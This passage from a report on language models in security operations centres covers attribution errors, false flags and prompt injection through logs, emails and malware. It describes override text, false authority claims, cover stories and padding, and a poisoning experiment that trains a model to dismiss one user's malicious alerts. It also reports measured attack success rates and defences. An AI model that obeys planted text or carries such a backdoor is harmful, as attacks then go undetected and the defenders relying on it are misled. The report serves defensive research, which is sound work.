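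A shortlist makes attribution easier, but an analyst starting an investigation doesn't have one. *AURA* (2025) tested four models against the more than 150 groups in ATT&CK. GPT-4o named the right group first in 63% of cases and had it among its first two choices in 73%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right country in 83%. These percentages are consistent with a test of thirty cases. If that was the size, the 95% confidence interval for the 63% runs from about 46% to 78%. Countries are easier to identify partly because there are fewer of them. A model can also narrow down the country considerably from who would have a motive to attack the victim, but motive is the clue an impostor can most easily supply.

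When Meng and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, across all their threat intelligence tasks, contradictory sources mattered more than misleading associations. For the general models, the shares were 35.9% and 20.4% of cases, and a case could count under both. In one example, two sets of reports on the same activity gave different culprits, one because of how the attackers named their domains and the other because of similar malware. The model switched between the two groups within a single answer, and in one case merged them. Closer examination showed that they were separate campaigns. (The exact shares need some caution. For the specialised models, the paper gives 11.6% for misleading associations as a whole but 17.7% for one type of them.)

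A model that picks one of two conflicting reports without mentioning the conflict gives an answer that looks settled, whereas one that switches between answers at least lets the reader see that something is wrong. Meng and colleagues recommend that the model state which source supports which group and decline to choose when the evidence is insufficient.

### Wrong indicators and thin profiles

Attribution also suffers when the model gets the underlying evidence wrong. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on tasks drawn from the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini got 31% of the indicators of compromise it extracted from articles wrong, and the other models got between 12% and 18% wrong. In one case, a model reported a commit ID as the hash of a malicious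 file. The two look alike, but a commit ID identifies a change to a program's source code. A search for that ID among the file hashes on a company's machines would find no match, and an analyst could easily take this as a sign that the malicious file was absent.

The models did much worse at listing the attackers' methods. Only 28% of the ATT&CK methods GPT-4o listed were correct, and it found 23% of the methods experts had identified. For o3-mini, the figures were 35% and 18%. Anyone who compares such a list with the records of known groups is mostly comparing errors, and common methods will match many groups by chance.

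Chen and colleagues also had the models describe the attackers and causes of incidents reported in 412 articles. A language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, using criteria drawn up with experts, and agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time in a check on about 100 articles. GPT-4o's descriptions of attackers scored 1.5 for accuracy and 1.1 for completeness. One model wrote little about WIRTE beyond its links to Hamas and the Gaza Cybergang. The experts wanted to know how long the group had been active, whom it usually attacked and how it got in. Those details would have let a reader judge whether WIRTE was a plausible culprit, so a thin profile makes a wrong attribution harder to question.

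The descriptions by o3-mini were better, scoring 3.7 for accuracy, but they scored 4.8 for clarity and only 3.0 for crediting their sources, so a reader would probably trust them more than they deserved. (The fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores match o3-mini's to within 0.001 on all six criteria, which is unlikely for two different models, so one set may be a copying error.) o3-mini scored higher for accuracy on the causes of incidents, at 4.6. Articles usually explain how an attack worked, but identifying the attacker takes more inference.

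### How often newer models guess

None of these four tests includes a model released in 2026. The best model tested, GPT-5, is well behind current ones, so attribution error rates have probably fallen. But the frontier agents in *LEGION* still listed many wrong indicators, so some of the errors persist.

More recent figures exist for how often models guess instead of declining to answer, a related problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by asking models factual questions. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which the firm published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

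In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise from 51% to 59% may not mean that the newer Astra guesses more, because in late October Artificial Analysis changed the questions and removed those that had become too easy.

A guessing rate of 59% means that a model answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer, on 59% of the questions it did not get right. It does not mean that 59% of the model's attributions are wrong. If a model answers 80 questions in 100 correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, it gives about 12 wrong answers and declines to answer 8. Only Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the questions right than GPT-6.2 Astra. The test measures what a model remembers, whereas an attribution agent can usually search for evidence.

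Still, the test is easier than attribution in one respect, because its questions have known answers. For many intrusions, nobody outside the attacking group knows who was responsible, so the right answer is "unknown". An analyst who asks a model to name from memory the group that uses a certain tool shouldn't assume that a definite answer is correct. A SOC that uses models this way has a good reason to choose one that declines to answer more often.

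### False flags

Attackers sometimes plant false evidence to mislead investigators. The best-known case is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted computer systems at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. Researchers found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that a hidden header in the file, which records the software used to build a program, did not match the code. Someone had copied it from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. In 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Early reports that rely on planted evidence stay online after the correction, so a model that ignores dates can repeat the false attribution years later.

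Models are not very good at spotting such tricks. Meng and colleagues had their fifteen models judge whether evidence was deliberately misleading. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.679. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.501, and the weakest specialised model 0.286. If half of the cases were false flags, a program that answered "false flag" every time would score 0.667, almost as well as GPT-5. (If they were rarer, GPT-5's result is more impressive.)

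The researchers then tried changing details such as the date or the victim's industry and checking whether the model's answer changed. This check raised GPT-5's score to 0.767. They deliberately left the attackers' tools and methods unchanged because they treated these as the real evidence, so the check would be of little use against an attacker who had carefully copied another group's tools.

Copying a hacking group's methods used to take skill and time. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents make it easy. They instructed agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five state-linked groups, including Lazarus and Russia's APT28, in 20 simulated attacks on two practice networks. In the ten attacks on the less well-defended network, between 55% and 80% of the methods the agents used appeared in the ATT&CK entry for the group they were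 imitating.

Balassone and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that builds security agents, conclude that analysts could plausibly mistake the imitations for the real groups. They didn't test this, because nobody in the experiment had to name the attacker. The agents' instructions came from the same ATT&CK entries that the researchers used to score the agents, and many groups share the more common methods. None of the agents wrote its own malware, so the imitations lacked the kind of evidence that is hardest to copy.

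In all 20 attacks, the agents began with the same methods, whichever group they were imitating. The first alerts from such an attack therefore give a SOC's language model no basis for naming who is behind it.

Attacking agents may also leave traces in their writing and behaviour. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) used decoy systems to get such agents to write short texts, then identified the underlying model from the text and the agent's behaviour. It picked the right model from 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time. When six of the models were told to give a false name, their wording still helped to identify them. This kind of evidence might link two attacks, but it doesn't identify the people behind them, because rival groups can rent the same model.

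An attacker can also fake reports about an intrusion without changing the intrusion itself. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, to write false threat reports. Cybersecurity professionals were about as likely to judge the fake reports true as the genuine ones. A false report can mislead a model or an analyst just by being among the sources they consult, without prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads).

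### Whether analysts catch a wrong name

None of these studies measured how often analysts accept a wrong attribution from a model, and apparently no other study has either. The experiment by Ranade and colleagues comes closest. It suggests that professionals can't rely on a report's style to tell whether it is true, and current models write far better than GPT-2. But the participants were judging whether a text was genuine, not who was behind an attack, and the false text did not come as advice from a tool they used every day.

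Researchers have tested how often people accept wrong AI verdicts in other security tasks, but those rates may underestimate how often analysts accept wrong attributions. An analyst who doubts a verdict can check the organisation's own logs, but checking an attribution means relying on outside reports, and the model may have taken its mistake from the same ones. The MOVEit case would make a good test. Researchers could give one group of analysts the early evidence with a draft that names Silence, give a second group the same evidence with no name attached, and compare how many in each group settle on Silence.

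## Where attackers can write text that the model reads

Attackers write part of the evidence used to investigate them, and they may want it to be misunderstood. They choose the web addresses they request, the user names they try, the names of the files they leave behind and the text of the emails they send. Security tools record all of this exactly as it arrives, because an altered record would be poor evidence. Ordinary log software only stores and searches the text, but a language model interprets it, so what an attacker writes can change the model's conclusions.

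### From a web request to a summary

Suppose an attacker probes a company's website for weaknesses. Each request includes a user agent, a short text in which a browser or other program identifies itself. The attacker can put anything there, and the web server does not check it. This attacker gives the name of a well-known vulnerability scanner and adds that the company has scheduled a security test.

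| Stage | What happens to the text | What still shows that the visitor wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The attacker's program sends it as the user agent | It arrives from outside, with the rest of the request |
| Server log | The server copies it next to the time, the network address and its own response code | Its position in the line, for a reader who knows the format |
| SIEM | The software stores it in a field called "user agent" | The field name |
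| Model's input | The triage tool pastes the search results in after the model's instructions | The field name, if the tool keeps it |
| Summary | The model writes that the requests came from a scheduled security test | Nothing |

The server recorded the time and the response code, and took the network address from the connection. The attacker supplied the user agent and the page requested. An experienced analyst who reads the log line knows which fields the attacker supplied. The summary loses this distinction because it makes the scheduled test look like the model's own finding. To discover the mistake, the analyst would have to open the log and notice that the only evidence for the test is text the visitor sent.

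Cloud logs have the same weakness because cloud providers record user agents and the names of stored files word for word. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) call these logs "partly adversary authored". They built an agent that investigates anyone who touches a decoy, a storage area that no legitimate program has a reason to open. If the decoy accepts uploads, an intruder can leave a file whose name contains a message for the model. They recommend separating what the provider determined, such as the account, from what the client supplied, and clearly marking the client's text before the model reads it. Their prototype uses only the provider's fields to group events but lacks the other safeguards.

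In ten test scenarios, every statement in the agent's reports could be traced to something it had observed. Tracing statements this way is a good check against details the agent invented, but it doesn't help against false statements an attacker planted, such as in a file name, because those are in the logs too.

### Instructions, cover stories and padding

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model reads. It can work because a triage tool usually gives the model its instructions and the evidence as one run of text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, compares this to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. An injection is indirect when it arrives in an email, a file or a web page. The attacker then needs no access to the model, because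 the SOC's software delivers the text.

The user agent in the example was a cover story, which is false but plausible context that makes malicious activity look legitimate. It contained no instructions. Attackers also use padding, which is a large amount of irrelevant text that can make a malicious message look ordinary or take too long to analyse. Security companies often use "prompt injection" for instructions, cover stories and padding alike, so their counts are hard to compare. A filter that looks for instructions will not detect a cover story or padding such as a copied newsletter.

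### Hidden text in emails

An email can contain text that its recipient never sees. The sender can set the font size to zero or match the text colour to the background, and a model that receives the email's source code still reads all of it. In a laboratory demonstration, the security company Forcepoint hid instructions in an invoice email, and the model's summary gave false dates and an amount more than five times the real one. According to ReversingLabs, the recipient could see 537 of the 1,009 characters that the model received.

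The cases from real attacks are less clear. In August 2025 a researcher named Anurag analysed a phishing email that warned Gmail users that their passwords were about to expire (Cyber Security News, *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection*). The plain-text part of the email, which most mail programs don't display if there is a formatted version, contained instructions for an AI system. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes them as orders to reason at great length and from at least ten perspectives. They did not include a request to classify the email as harmless, so the most likely aim was to slow down or exhaust the analysis. Anurag thought the wording strongly suggested prompt injection but said it might be noise or a false flag. There is no report that the email delayed or misled any tool.

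The attacker's intent is much clearer in an email sent on 6 September 2025. It posed as an invoice from Booking.com, and the security company StrongestLayer found that it contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify it as harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports that the hidden text also described the email as a routine, low-risk notification from a business partner and included irrelevant remarks in several languages. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022. There is no evidence that the hidden text fooled a scanner.

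In May 2026 Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two campaigns that used padding. A fake cloud storage renewal notice contained text from a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health insurance message contained a scene from a romance novel. The senders presumably hoped that a model would mistake the emails for newsletters and stories that people subscribe to. Sublime's software identified the story as an attempt at evasion, and flagged the storage notice by other signs, such as suspicious links, urgent language and a sender who had never written before. Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had seen a few dozen unique cases that week, but "we did not see it work".

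In Sublime's June example, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) found a phishing email containing text that imitated a browser's notes on its open tabs. The text was written in the first person, as though an AI assistant were describing its own work, and ended with a statement that the assistant ignores embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted a scanner to treat this text as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link. They acknowledge that part of it might instead have been a tracking marker. Alternatively, the sender may have used an AI assistant to write the email and accidentally pasted in some of its background text. Sublime's software flagged the emails as malicious.

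Kopriva (2026), in *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment*, examined a file of about 2.6 megabytes from a message that an email filter had caught. The working phishing page took up only 11 kilobytes. Nearly all the rest was the letter X, repeated about 430,000 times and encoded so that each one took up six times its normal space. Kopriva suspected that the sender wanted an AI scanner to run out of time or skip the file, because the file was too small to exceed the size limits of ordinary scanners. He called this "only an informed speculation".

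### Malware and software packages

An attacker can put text in a program that the program never uses, in case a model reads the code. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, which someone uploaded to the malware-sharing site VirusTotal in June 2025. Its author named it Skynet and included text telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and report that there was no malware. The researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instructions. The program looked like an unfinished prototype, and its author's motive is unknown.

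A package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code, contained a similar line telling any AI reader that the code was legitimate and tested. The Hacker News (2025) reports that a user uploaded the package in February 2024 and that it had 18,988 downloads by December 2025. The downloads don't show that the line worked, because most developers install packages without asking a model about them. Koi Security, which found the text, did not know whether it had fooled any tool.

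In two cases discovered in June 2026, the attackers instead tried to stop the model from giving a verdict at all. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines Mac malware that the researchers link to North Korea with high confidence. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and failed operations, formatted like the text that a triage tool sends to a model. They might lead a model to treat its session as broken and abandon the analysis. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether this works. VirusTotal's conventional scanners missed the file, but they don't read such messages, so this doesn't show whether the trick works.

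Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, gave several models a file from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The file began with text that resembled classified documents about weapons, which can trigger the safety filter around a model and make the model refuse to answer. Claude refused in every setup, including the chatbot and the coding agent. Gemini refused when software called it directly but identified the malware in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

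This is the best evidence in these cases that planted text can work against widely used models, though it comes from one file, and companies often adjust their filters. The models that refused had not judged the file safe, and Cohen saw some of them begin to describe the suspicious code before the filter deleted the answer. Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on the surrounding software. The malware passes if that software records "no answer" as "nothing found", but if it sends refusals to an analyst, the planted text draws attention to the file. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* describes the same trick in Hades, another campaign against software packages, but says only that it might stop cursory checks.

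### Public threat reports

An agent that looks up a domain or a malware family on the web may read pages that anyone could have written. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched an archive of two to three billion web pages a month for common forms of prompt injection. It found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and messages telling AI systems to stay away. A smaller number tried to steal data or delete files, mostly by crude means. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not say how many there were, so the rise could amount to a handful of pages. The search relied on familiar phrases, so it would have missed a false threat report that contained no instruction.

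Many of the matches came from research papers and security articles that quoted injections as examples. Google rightly excluded these from its count of attacks, but a SOC's model is unusually likely to read such articles, and a quoted injection contains the same words as the original. If a researcher publishes the full text of an injection found in malware, that text could disrupt the model's answer when an analyst asks about the malware.

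### A model trained to overlook one user

An attacker can also tamper with the model, so that the evidence contains nothing unusual. Many organisations download free models that someone else has fine-tuned for security work. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested what could happen if that person had added false examples. They wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, and used most of them to train two small models. For the poisoned versions, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled harmless. They then tested the models on new alerts, including malicious ones from Alice:

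| Model | Training | Accuracy on the general test | Alice's malicious alerts judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None added | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from Alice. They also scored far better than the untrained versions, so Karlsen and Eilertsen argue that a SOC could adopt one as an improvement, and an attacker could then use Alice's account unnoticed.

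The results support this less well than the 100% figure suggests. About 85% of the alerts were harmless, so a program that called everything harmless would have scored about 85%, more than either poisoned model. The clean Qwen model barely beat that score and already missed most of Alice's attacks, so its results are weak evidence about poisoning. Llama's are better evidence, since its miss rate rose from 20% to 100%. But Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the poisoned models missed attacks from other users. The models may have learned to dismiss alerts about Alice specifically, or to dismiss nearly all alerts, which a SOC would notice much sooner.

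Giving a model the same malicious alerts under different user names would separate the two explanations. A SOC could run this check before adopting a model, but it would have to guess which trigger the attacker chose, which could also be a file name or a network address. The experiment shows a possible attack, but it used very simple alerts, and nobody has found the attack in a working SOC.

### How common planted text is

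The largest count comes from Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026). The company, which sells email security, detected more than a million phishing emails with hidden text between April and mid-July 2026, all promising rewards or gift cards from shops. It says the hidden text targets both traditional and AI-based filters. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at the software security organisation OWASP, told ReversingLabs that attackers were experimenting with indirect prompt injection and that criminals were selling tools for it, but that he had not seen evidence that indirect prompt injection had become "a routine, large-scale email attack technique".

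These accounts are compatible because Barracuda mostly counted padding. The hidden text in its examples consisted of random stories and project notes, which spammers used long before language models. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, monitored the practice from March 2024 to July 2025 and found it widespread in spam. In one English phishing email, hidden French words confused Microsoft's language detection. Talos also showed that a little hidden text could change how GPT-4o mini interpreted a phishing email. The same padding can therefore affect both conventional filters and those that use language models, so it is unclear from the million emails how many senders had a language model in mind.

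Padding is probably common, but text written specifically to give orders to a security model still appears to be much rarer. Bertiger and Wescott say that the kind of injection that makes headlines accounts for less than 1% of what Sublime sees, though they do not give the total. Sublime, like Barracuda, sells protection against these attacks and has a commercial reason to publicise them, so its low figure is fairly convincing.

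The success rate of planted text is harder to judge from such cases, because security companies mostly write about the emails and files they caught. An email that fooled every filter would be in someone's inbox, and unless the recipient reported it, nobody would have a reason to inspect its source code. Wescott says Sublime did not see the technique work, but Sublime would not necessarily have known if it had.

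None of these real cases involves a cover story in a log. Attackers may not have tried it much, since few SOCs let a model close alerts from their logs. But such a story would also be harder to recognise than a romance novel in an invoice, because a user agent that names a vulnerability scanner looks like thousands of genuine ones.

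## How often planted text changes the model's answer

Researchers measure the effect of planted text by adding it to the logs of simulated attacks and counting how often the model calls an attack harmless or leaves it out. Published success rates range from 0% to 96%. They depend heavily on the model, its task and whether the attacker can retry after failing.

### Four kinds of text against an older model

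Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, compared different kinds of planted text under the same conditions. For each of three tasks, they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords and data smuggled out through domain-name lookups. They added one piece of planted text to each attack entry, in a randomly chosen field that an attacker can write to. Depending on the task, GPT-4o-mini then classified the entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

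The planted text took four forms. An override told the model to disregard its instructions. A false claim of authority pretended to come from the SOC's own staff. Imitated formatting made it look as though the log had ended and a verdict followed. The fourth form was an override dressed up as encoded text. With no defences in place, the success rates were:

| Planted text | Attacks classified as harmless | Summaries distorted | Advice to take no action |
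|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated formatting | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Fake encoding | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Overrides never produced a harmless label in classification, with or without defences. Developers have long trained models to resist this trick. Pandey and Bhujang's simple simulation of an AI analyst, built from the results of earlier studies, predicted that overrides would succeed 92% of the time. Success rates from older research can therefore be badly out of date, and that now applies to this experiment too, since its only model dates from 2024.

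All 48 combinations of text, task and defence changed the attack entries, so there is no direct measure of how often GPT-4o-mini would have missed these attacks anyway. But the fake encoding never worked on any task, which suggests that the model could recognise nearly all of these attacks, unless the odd text itself made it suspicious. If so, the false claims of authority account for almost all of the 82 attacks (68%) it called harmless.

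A program generated the log entries from templates for each type of attack, which probably made the attacks easier to recognise than real ones. The entries also didn't pass through real logging software, which shortens long fields and rearranges others, and so could destroy planted text or make it more convincing. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 hacking conference, describes tests of which fields survive processing by a working SIEM and still influence the agents that read them.

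### Why summaries fared worst

To classify a log entry, the model has to choose one label, and an obvious SQL injection is strong evidence for a particular label. A summary involves more choices, such as which details to include and how firmly to state a conclusion. Planted text that looks like the end of the log followed by a verdict can influence all of these choices.

Part of the difference between 96% and 17% also comes from the scoring, which gave summaries more ways to fail than classifications. Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as distorted if it followed the planted instruction, omitted the attack or ended by judging the activity harmless when the log showed otherwise. They counted a classification as a failure only if the label was "benign".

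In the undefended test of imitated formatting, 96% of the summaries were distorted, meaning they left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None counted as giving an explicit "benign" verdict, so a monitor that looked for that word would miss the distorted summaries, and an analyst who read only the summary might too.

The zero is doubtful, however, because the one successful summary that Pandey and Bhujang quote from this type of attack describes the entry as "classified as benign", which should have counted as an explicit verdict. A search for the word "benign" might therefore catch more than their figures suggest. Checking whether the summary mentions the attack named in the original alert would be more reliable, because it would also catch summaries that leave the attack out.

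### What simple defences achieved

Pandey and Bhujang tried three defences. The simplest put each field between tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that blanked out suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags and the warning but, instead of using the filter, made the model choose its answer from a short list of labels or prewritten sentences.

On average, these defences reduced the success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%, 13.2% and 11.8%. But half of the planted text hardly worked to begin with, and an attacker would have little reason to use it. This table instead gives the success rate of whichever kind of text worked best in each case:

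| Defence | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags and warning | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags, warning and filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags, warning and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Fixed answers had the best average, but the filter did slightly better by this measure. Each rate has a margin of error of about seven to nine percentage points, so the small differences may be due to chance. In classification, false claims of authority succeeded 15% of the time with tags alone and 33% with fixed answers. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a restricted choice pushes doubtful cases towards "benign". It also prevents the model from mentioning a strange claim in the entry.

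The 38% for summaries is especially worrying because the model could only choose a sentence from a list. Imitated formatting had already changed how the model read the log, so restricting the form of its answer didn't stop it from choosing a misleading sentence.

### Attacks lost without an attacker's help

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested newer models on attacks that were harder to detect than the obvious ones given to GPT-4o-mini. The simulated company in the tests had 200 employees and 35 log sources, and was based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The 26 types of attack resembled legitimate activity, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage.

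Detection software combined weak signals into alerts. The model received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as a person's role and whether they were on call. Its instructions were to treat every field as untrusted data. If the model answered "benign" with at least 70% confidence, the system closed the alert.

The scored part of a two-day run included 73 attacks, and the detection software raised at least one alert for 39 of them. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small model, then closed every alert for 17 of the 39 (44%). Gemini 4, at a low reasoning setting, did so for 12 (31%). No analyst would have seen these attacks. But Gemini 4 also cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day. When Canale gave Gemini 4 tools to investigate further, it closed every alert for 9 attacks and let through 9.3 false alarms a day.

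Planted text accounts for very little of these losses. The simulated logs contained fixed instructions in 10% of the fields that an attacker could write to, but such instructions had almost no effect when Canale tested them separately. The models cited only events that were in the material they received, so the failures came from how they interpreted it.

Canale distinguishes a closed alert from a lost attack. Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack, but some of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. A SOC that counts only wrongly closed alerts can't tell how many attacks have no open alerts left.

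### Fixed instructions and cover stories

Canale compared the same attacks with and without planted instructions. With instructions in half of the writable fields, flash-lite encountered them in 13 attacks and Gemini 4 in 7, and neither model closed an attack because of them. Canale then put instructions in every writable field of the attacks' own events. This led flash-lite to close one more attack, but also to keep three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of the instructions, and in some cases they led it to treat the attack as more suspicious.

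All seven attempts against Gemini 4 failed, which is encouraging but weak evidence. Seven failures would still be possible, though unlikely, if the true success rate were as high as 41%.

An attacker who adapted did better. Canale had flash-lite play the attacker and write text for the fields that an intruder controls. It learned only the verdict on each attempt and could then try something else. The test used 46 attacks when flash-lite was also the target, but a spending limit ended the Gemini 4 test after 28. The attacker targeted only those that the model had not already closed by itself:

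| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without planted text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Attacks then targeted | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |

The planted text that worked falsely described the activity as routine or authorised work. Warning the model not to obey instructions in the logs gives little protection, because the model can correctly treat the description as data and still base its answer on it.

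Flash-lite dismissed 34 of 46 attacks (74%) and Gemini 4 dismissed 8 of 28 (29%), including those they dismissed without a cover story. Cover stories doubled the number of attacks Gemini 4 dismissed, from four to eight.

Real attackers would rarely learn the verdict so easily. They might infer it from whether the SOC cuts off their access, but that takes time and gives only a rough answer. The rates after one attempt are a better guide to what an attacker could expect without feedback, though they rest on few cases. Gemini 4's 17% is 4 attacks out of 24, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 37%. Failed attempts are also risky for the attacker, since the model called the activity malicious in more than four-fifths of all attempts. However, the attacker was a small model, and a stronger one might well write more convincing stories.

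Some of the success from retrying may have been luck. Canale put the background rate of flipped verdicts in the earlier comparison at about 10%. If every retry had an independent 10% chance of flipping the verdict, 57% of the attacks would succeed within eight attempts, which is almost exactly flash-lite's rate. Luck explains the other results less well. Flash-lite's rate was 22% after a single attempt, and Gemini 4's did not rise between the first attempt and the fourth. A test with meaningless text in place of the stories would help show how much of the effect came from persuasion.

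### Safeguards outside the model

Canale's main safeguard, which the paper calls a harness, is a fixed rule in ordinary software that lets the model close an alert only if the model is at least 90% confident and the detection software has given the alert a risk score below 0.9. When the attacker kept trying cover stories, the rule reduced the attacker's success rate against flash-lite from 56% to 30% after eight attempts, and against Gemini 4 from 17% to 8% after four. When the attacker did not adapt the text, the rule caught 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had missed. The rule also added 4.6 false alarms a day.

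The risk score is probably the more reliable half of the rule. The stated confidence comes from the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead, and it was not very informative to begin with. The Brier score measures the gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, with zero as the best result. Flash-lite's confidence scored 0.25, the same as a model that always gave a probability of 50%.

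Canale's complete system relied less on the model. It sent rare, severe alerts straight to analysts, along with any alert whose risk score was at least 0.9. It also traced the links between people, devices and programs, so that one attack usually raised several alerts. Over three simulated runs it detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those would have reached analysts whatever the model answered. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4's answers, and none were lost.

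The attacker could write text into the evidence for 8 of those 25. One closed without any planted text when Canale scored it again, so the attacker targeted the other seven, with four rounds of cover stories for each. None of the seven was fully closed. In two cases, the cover story led Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but another alert stayed open because the attacker couldn't write to its evidence.

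Seven attacks are too few to show that the system is safe. Gemini 4 missed four attacks in three further runs. The detection software found only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had set aside while tuning its rules, and no safeguard around the model can catch an attack that never raises an alert. Several alerts per attack also mean more work for analysts. In a separate test, they had 4.3 files to open per detected attack when the links were traced, compared with 2.2 when signals were combined in a simpler way.

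### Training a model to resist

A SOC could also train a model on its own past alerts. Canale did this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and tested it on the same 46 attacks, using text the attacker had written for the two Gemini models. After training on examples with the right answers, the model closed 28% of the attacks without planted text and 36% to 40% with it. After further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, it closed 15% without planted text and 13% to 21% with it. The attacker had not adapted its text to the trained models, so the rates with planted text probably understate the danger.

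The improvement did not extend to unfamiliar attacks. In a separate experiment, Canale left ten attack types out of the training. A model trained once on the right answers wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about these attacks. Six versions that then went through reinforcement learning wrongly closed between 43% and 86%. A second round of ordinary training, in place of reinforcement learning, reduced the rate to 13%. A SOC that tested such a model only on attacks from its own history could easily pick a version that wrongly closes alerts about new ones.

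All the trained models also output 90% confidence with every answer, because every training example used that figure. The harness's confidence rule therefore never stopped them.

### Why a reassuring claim may go unchecked

A cover story is a reassuring claim that there is nothing to investigate. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether models accept reassuring claims more readily than alarming ones, though they used program code instead of security logs. They gave language models C and C++ functions, some with a known vulnerability and some with the vulnerability fixed. Most of the functions came with notes from an analysis tool, and the researchers had changed some of these notes to claim that a missing safety check existed or that an existing check was missing.

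DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant code and 64% when given falsely reassuring ones. False alarms made the model more accurate on fixed functions, the opposite of the intended effect. It correctly cleared 79% of them with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes. The alarms seem to have prompted the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then found.

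Liu and Gao repeated the test on seven more models. Compared with true notes, false assurances made the models an average of 11 percentage points more likely to call vulnerable code safe. False alarms made them about 6 points less likely to call fixed code vulnerable. Four of the seven models found significantly fewer vulnerabilities when given false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 points. But Kimi K2.6 called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes, so neither kind of false note changed its verdicts much.

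The models often failed to check assurances they could have refuted. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. When separately prompted to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap, because the model has to read more code to establish that a check is absent than to find one that exists.

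This applies only partly to security logs. In the code experiment, the function contained everything needed to refute a false claim. An alert that mentions authorised maintenance seldom includes the change calendar, so even a careful model may be unable to check the claim. The code experiment's prompt also described the tool's analysis as exact for the code provided, which encouraged the models to trust it, whereas Canale's prompt instructed models to distrust every field. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in a SOC, and Canale did not test whether false alarms in logs backfire in the same way. But the code experiment shows that models can search less thoroughly for a problem after reading a claim that there isn't one.

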